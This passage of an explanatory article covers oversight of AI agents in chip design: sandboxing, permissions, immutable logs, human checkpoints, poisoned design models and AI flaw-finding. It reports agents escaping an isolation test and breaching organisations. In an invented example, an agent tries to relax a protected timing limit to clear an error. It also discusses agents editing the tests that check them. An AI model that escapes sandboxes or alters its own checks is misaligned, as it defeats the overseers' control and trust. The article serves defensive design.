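| 2 | Each agent does one task, and an engineer coordinates them | Engineers converse with a language model |
| 3 | Agents coordinate with one another | The model reasons about complex problems |
| 4 | A further layer directs the agents and adapts the workflow | Agents carry out workflows |
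| 5 | Agents make decisions, and people validate them at set checkpoints | Agents take a design from specification through verification with minimal human intervention |

Cadence's level 4 could include much of what Synopsys puts at levels 2 to 4. Companies can also apply their own scales loosely. Cadence announced "Full Level 5 Autonomy" for ChipStack, but Rob Knoth, a senior director there, told Tom's Hardware that the demonstration was "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and that most of the technology was at an advanced level 4. According to Nenni, Synopsys still described its own level 5 as early exploration in March 2026, but later that year it told Tom's Hardware that its long-running agents had level 5 capabilities.

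Neither scale measures an agent's permissions. A level 5 agent that can change only one block may be less dangerous than a level 2 agent that can edit the foundry's rule file. For release approval, a buyer learns more from a list of the files an agent can write to than from its level.

### What the speed claims measure

All the headline speed claims come from the vendors. Synopsys claims that RTL validation with AgentEngineer is up to 50 times faster than with verification workflows that don't use it. Cadence claims a speedup of more than 40 times for one verification loop at Nvidia, from five weeks to less than a day, but Tom's Hardware lists who measured this as "not stated". Siemens claims a speedup of more than 10 times for characterising cell libraries. These are different tasks with different baselines, so the figures don't show which agent is fastest.

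Customers' figures can be much lower. In a Synopsys press release, Fujitsu reported productivity gains of 10% to 30% for writing RTL. In ETN's *Siemens puristi viikkojen verifiointityön tunteihin*, a Siemens manager said that an 80-fold gain in checking a circuit board came from a test by Siemens' own experts, and that the company had no comparable measurements from customers.

Even if a claimed speedup is correct, it applies to only part of a project. If verification takes half of the project's time and becomes 40 times faster, the whole project becomes roughly twice as fast.

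### OpenShell and Tymeline's limits

All three vendors use OpenShell, an Nvidia sandbox that lets a program reach only what a policy allows. Cadence runs its ChipStack agent inside OpenShell, which controls the agent's access to tools, computers and design data, according to Express Computer, a technology news site. In December, Synopsys (2026) presented OpenShell as an addition to the protections in Autopilot, its platform for running agents.

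An instruction such as "do not edit the rule file" works only if the agent follows it. A properly configured sandbox blocks the edit whatever the agent intends, but it does not check whether the circuits the agent writes to permitted files are sound. If a customer gives the agent write access to the whole repository, the sandbox will let it edit any file there, including any rule files.

Because the vendors share OpenShell, a flaw in it could affect all of them. Nvidia also designs accelerators, so some of its rivals may run agents on unreleased designs inside Nvidia's software. Those rivals will probably want to inspect the sandbox themselves.

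The start-up Tymeline is more precise about the limits on its agents, which track schedules and commitments across a chip project but don't design the chip. According to the broadcaster WFTV, the company says the agents cannot approve tape-out gates, authorise another manufacturing round, sign off on customer qualification or move people between teams. Tymeline says its software enforces these limits when an agent attempts one of these actions, so they don't depend on the agent following instructions.

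Tymeline's agents also prepare the material for design reviews, and an agent that chooses which evidence people see can indirectly affect a decision it isn't allowed to make.

None of the three EDA vendors cites an outside test of the limits on its agents in its product announcements. WFTV reports that Tymeline's public briefings don't fully explain how an outsider could verify its records. A stated limit doesn't prove that agents will stay within it. The evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's agents escaped a test meant to isolate them and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

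A customer can do a basic test of an agent's restrictions without the vendor's help. An engineer logs in to a copy of the system with the agent's credentials and tries each forbidden action, such as changing a rule file or deleting a log entry. This reveals rules that somebody forgot to set. Finding unexpected ways around the sandbox takes security specialists and much more time.

### Treating the agent as an insider

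Chip security researchers were concerned about insiders before these agents existed. *LLM for SoC Security* (Saha, Tarek and colleagues, 2023) describes an employee who uses authorised access to the design database to add harmful code. A design agent may have the same access, and it could do harm through a mistake, a fault in its training or instructions from an attacker. It therefore needs at least the controls a company would apply to an employee.

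An agent should have its own identity, because if it works under an engineer's account, the log can't show whether the agent or the engineer changed a file. Tymeline gives each agent a named identity, limited credentials and a human supervisor, and says that customers can suspend an agent's access without losing its history.

A design agent's identity should include the versions of its model and memory. Synopsys' platform gives agents memory that persists through a long project, and Synopsys is working with Nvidia on "self-improving agentic loops". An agent that behaved well in a company's tests in March may therefore act differently in June. The company could make the agent's permissions expire when the agent changes, and renew them only after repeating the tests.

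An agent should have access only to the files its task requires, and only for as long as the task takes. For example, an agent fixing the timing of a memory controller doesn't need to read the block that holds the chip's keys.

The agent also shouldn't be able to change the foundry's rules, the waiver list, the timing limits or the reference model, because these are used to check its work. This separation is harder to maintain for a verification agent, whose job includes writing tests. A company can let the agent write any number of tests while a separate team keeps the acceptance tests where the agent has no write access.

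In an analogue design trial, an Nvidia tool found gaps in the existing test suite, and Synopsys says this ultimately helped raise its agent's completion rate by 25%. As with ChipOmni's changing tests, someone should confirm that the new tests are at least as demanding as the old ones.

The agent must not hold a release key or be able to use an approver's signing device. It also shouldn't write the only log of its actions. Tymeline's agents produce a "decision receipt" that records the goal, the information consulted, the options considered and the approver, with a hash that reveals later changes. But if the agent supplies the list of options, the receipt is partly the agent's own account. A separate service should record the commands the agent ran and the files it changed, in a log the agent can't edit.

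### A late design change, from request to approval

In an invented example, a team is two weeks from tape-out when a timing report shows that a signal in the memory controller arrives 12 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) late.

1. An engineer opens a request. It lets the agent change only the memory controller's netlist and layout, and it expires after two days.
2. The agent starts work on a copy under its own identity. It tries to relax the timing limit, which would remove the error from the report. The limit is in a protected file, so the sandbox blocks the change and a separate service logs the attempt.
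3. The agent replaces three cells with faster ones and moves 11 wires. The signal now arrives on time in the agent's own run.
4. A separate account, which the agent can't use, applies the change to a clean copy and runs the full sign-off checks. They reveal that one of the moved wires is too close to its neighbour.
5. The agent proposes a waiver. The head of physical design refuses, so the agent moves the wire again. The separate account repeats all the checks, and the design passes.
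6. Two engineers compare the old and new versions. They confirm that only the three cells and the nearby wires have changed, and approve the patch.
7. The build system creates a new manifest. The release signers read the full reports and sign the manifest on their own devices.

The control that blocked the edit in step 2 ensures that a person decides whether to relax the timing limit and that the approvers can see that decision. Timing limits are sometimes wrong, and an engineer might reasonably relax this one, so the blocked edit doesn't prove that the agent is malicious.

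Step 6 works because the change is small. If the agent had rerun synthesis on the whole block, thousands of cells might have changed, too many for two engineers to check by eye. The request should therefore limit the size of the change as well as its location. If a larger repair is necessary, it should require a new request and a longer review.

### Poisoned models and AI tools that look for flaws

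An agent can stay within its permissions and still design a dangerous circuit. One possible cause is poisoning, in which someone adds tampered examples to a model's training data. The model might then write insecure code, perhaps only in certain situations, even though its users and developers intend no harm.

Design models are trained on far more examples than people can read. In Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, the start-up Cognichip says its datasets contain more than ten million training samples, some of them synthetic. Synopsys gave one of Nvidia's Nemotron models extra training for verification and reports that the model used tokens 11 times more efficiently than a leading general model and did 11% better on a measure of test coverage.

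Buyers cannot judge from such figures whether a model has been poisoned, because a poisoned model could do just as well on ordinary tasks. Vendors could also publish where their training data came from, how they screened it, and how often outside reviewers find security flaws in the code the model writes for sensitive blocks.

Having a second vendor's agent review the first agent's work may not help much. Burke (2026) reports in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* that all three vendors built their agents on Nvidia's AI software and use Nemotron models. A company could have a Synopsys agent write a block and a Cadence agent review it without knowing that both use the same underlying model. Synopsys and Siemens let customers choose other models, so a company can avoid this by choosing a different model for one of the agents.

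AI can also help find flaws. *ATLAS* (Tashdid, Tasnia and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-5, using designs with known security bugs from three editions of HACK@DAC, a hardware security contest. The tool first identifies what needs protection in the RTL, such as keys and access controls. It then looks up relevant types of weakness in a database and writes a formal property (a precise statement of what the circuit must never do) for each. Cadence's Jasper software tries to prove each property or find a counterexample.

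| Contest | Known weaknesses | Identified by the model without the database | Identified by the complete tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 20 | 6 | 17 |
| 2019 | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| 2021 | 17 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 48 | 13 | 39 |

The tool wrote a correct property for 33 of the 39 weaknesses it identified, or 69% of all 48 weaknesses. Most failures involved bugs that depended on behaviour the documentation didn't specify, so AI reviewers, like human ones, benefit from a clear specification.

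The test provides little evidence about hidden trojans. The contest bugs were public, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training, although its poor result without the database suggests memory alone wasn't enough. Five of the answers had no reference result, and Tashdid and colleagues assumed those answers were correct. All the designs contained bugs, and the study gives no false-alarm rate. When Jasper didn't confirm a warning, the researchers counted it as something to investigate rather than as a false alarm.

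The missing rate matters because flaws are rare. Suppose a chip has 500 blocks, one of which contains a hidden flaw. A tool finds such flaws 69% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of sound blocks. The share of its alarms that are real is

0.69 × 1 / (0.69 × 1 + 0.02 × 499)

or about 6%. Engineers would have to investigate roughly ten sound blocks, and there would still be a 31% chance that the tool had missed the flawed one. At that rate the tool would be worth using to decide where people look first, but a report with no alarms would not justify a release.

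### What a human checkpoint costs

Some developers want to remove people from verification. Cognichip's chief product officer describes its system as "self-verified", so that designers can concentrate on designing. Human checks slow down an agent, which may try hundreds of versions of a design. An agent that had to wait an hour for approval of each of 200 versions would spend more than eight days waiting.

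People can let the agent experiment on a copy of the design without approving each attempt, then review its work before it changes the official design, a waiver or a permission. Synopsys' *Teaching Agentic AI to Think Like an Engineer* similarly recommends human review where mistakes are costly.

Review at these points would preserve most of the claimed speedup. If Cadence's figure is right, a loop that used to take five weeks now takes about 21 hours. With a full day of review added, it would still be nearly 19 times faster than before. In physical design, Knoth says, a single tool run can take days or weeks, so half a day of review adds relatively little. Mistakes are also more expensive at that stage, which makes it a good place for a strict checkpoint.

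A checkpoint at the final release is even easier to justify. Suppose each day of delay costs a company $500,000, and a set of 2 nm masks costs $30 million, as Verkor's engineers estimate. A one-day checkpoint pays for itself if it prevents one wasted mask set in 60 releases, even without counting the months of delay from a respin.

The calculation depends on people at the checkpoint reading what they approve, which becomes harder as faster agents bring them more changes. Agents could also free up some time for careful review. The Siemens manager told ETN that a specialist may now have time to check only about 10% of a circuit board, and agents could run the routine simulations for the rest.

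A company can record how often each checkpoint leads to a correction. If reviewers approve 50 changes in a row without correcting any, the agent may be very good or the reviewers may have stopped reading the changes. The company can find out which by planting flaws and seeing whether the reviewers catch them.
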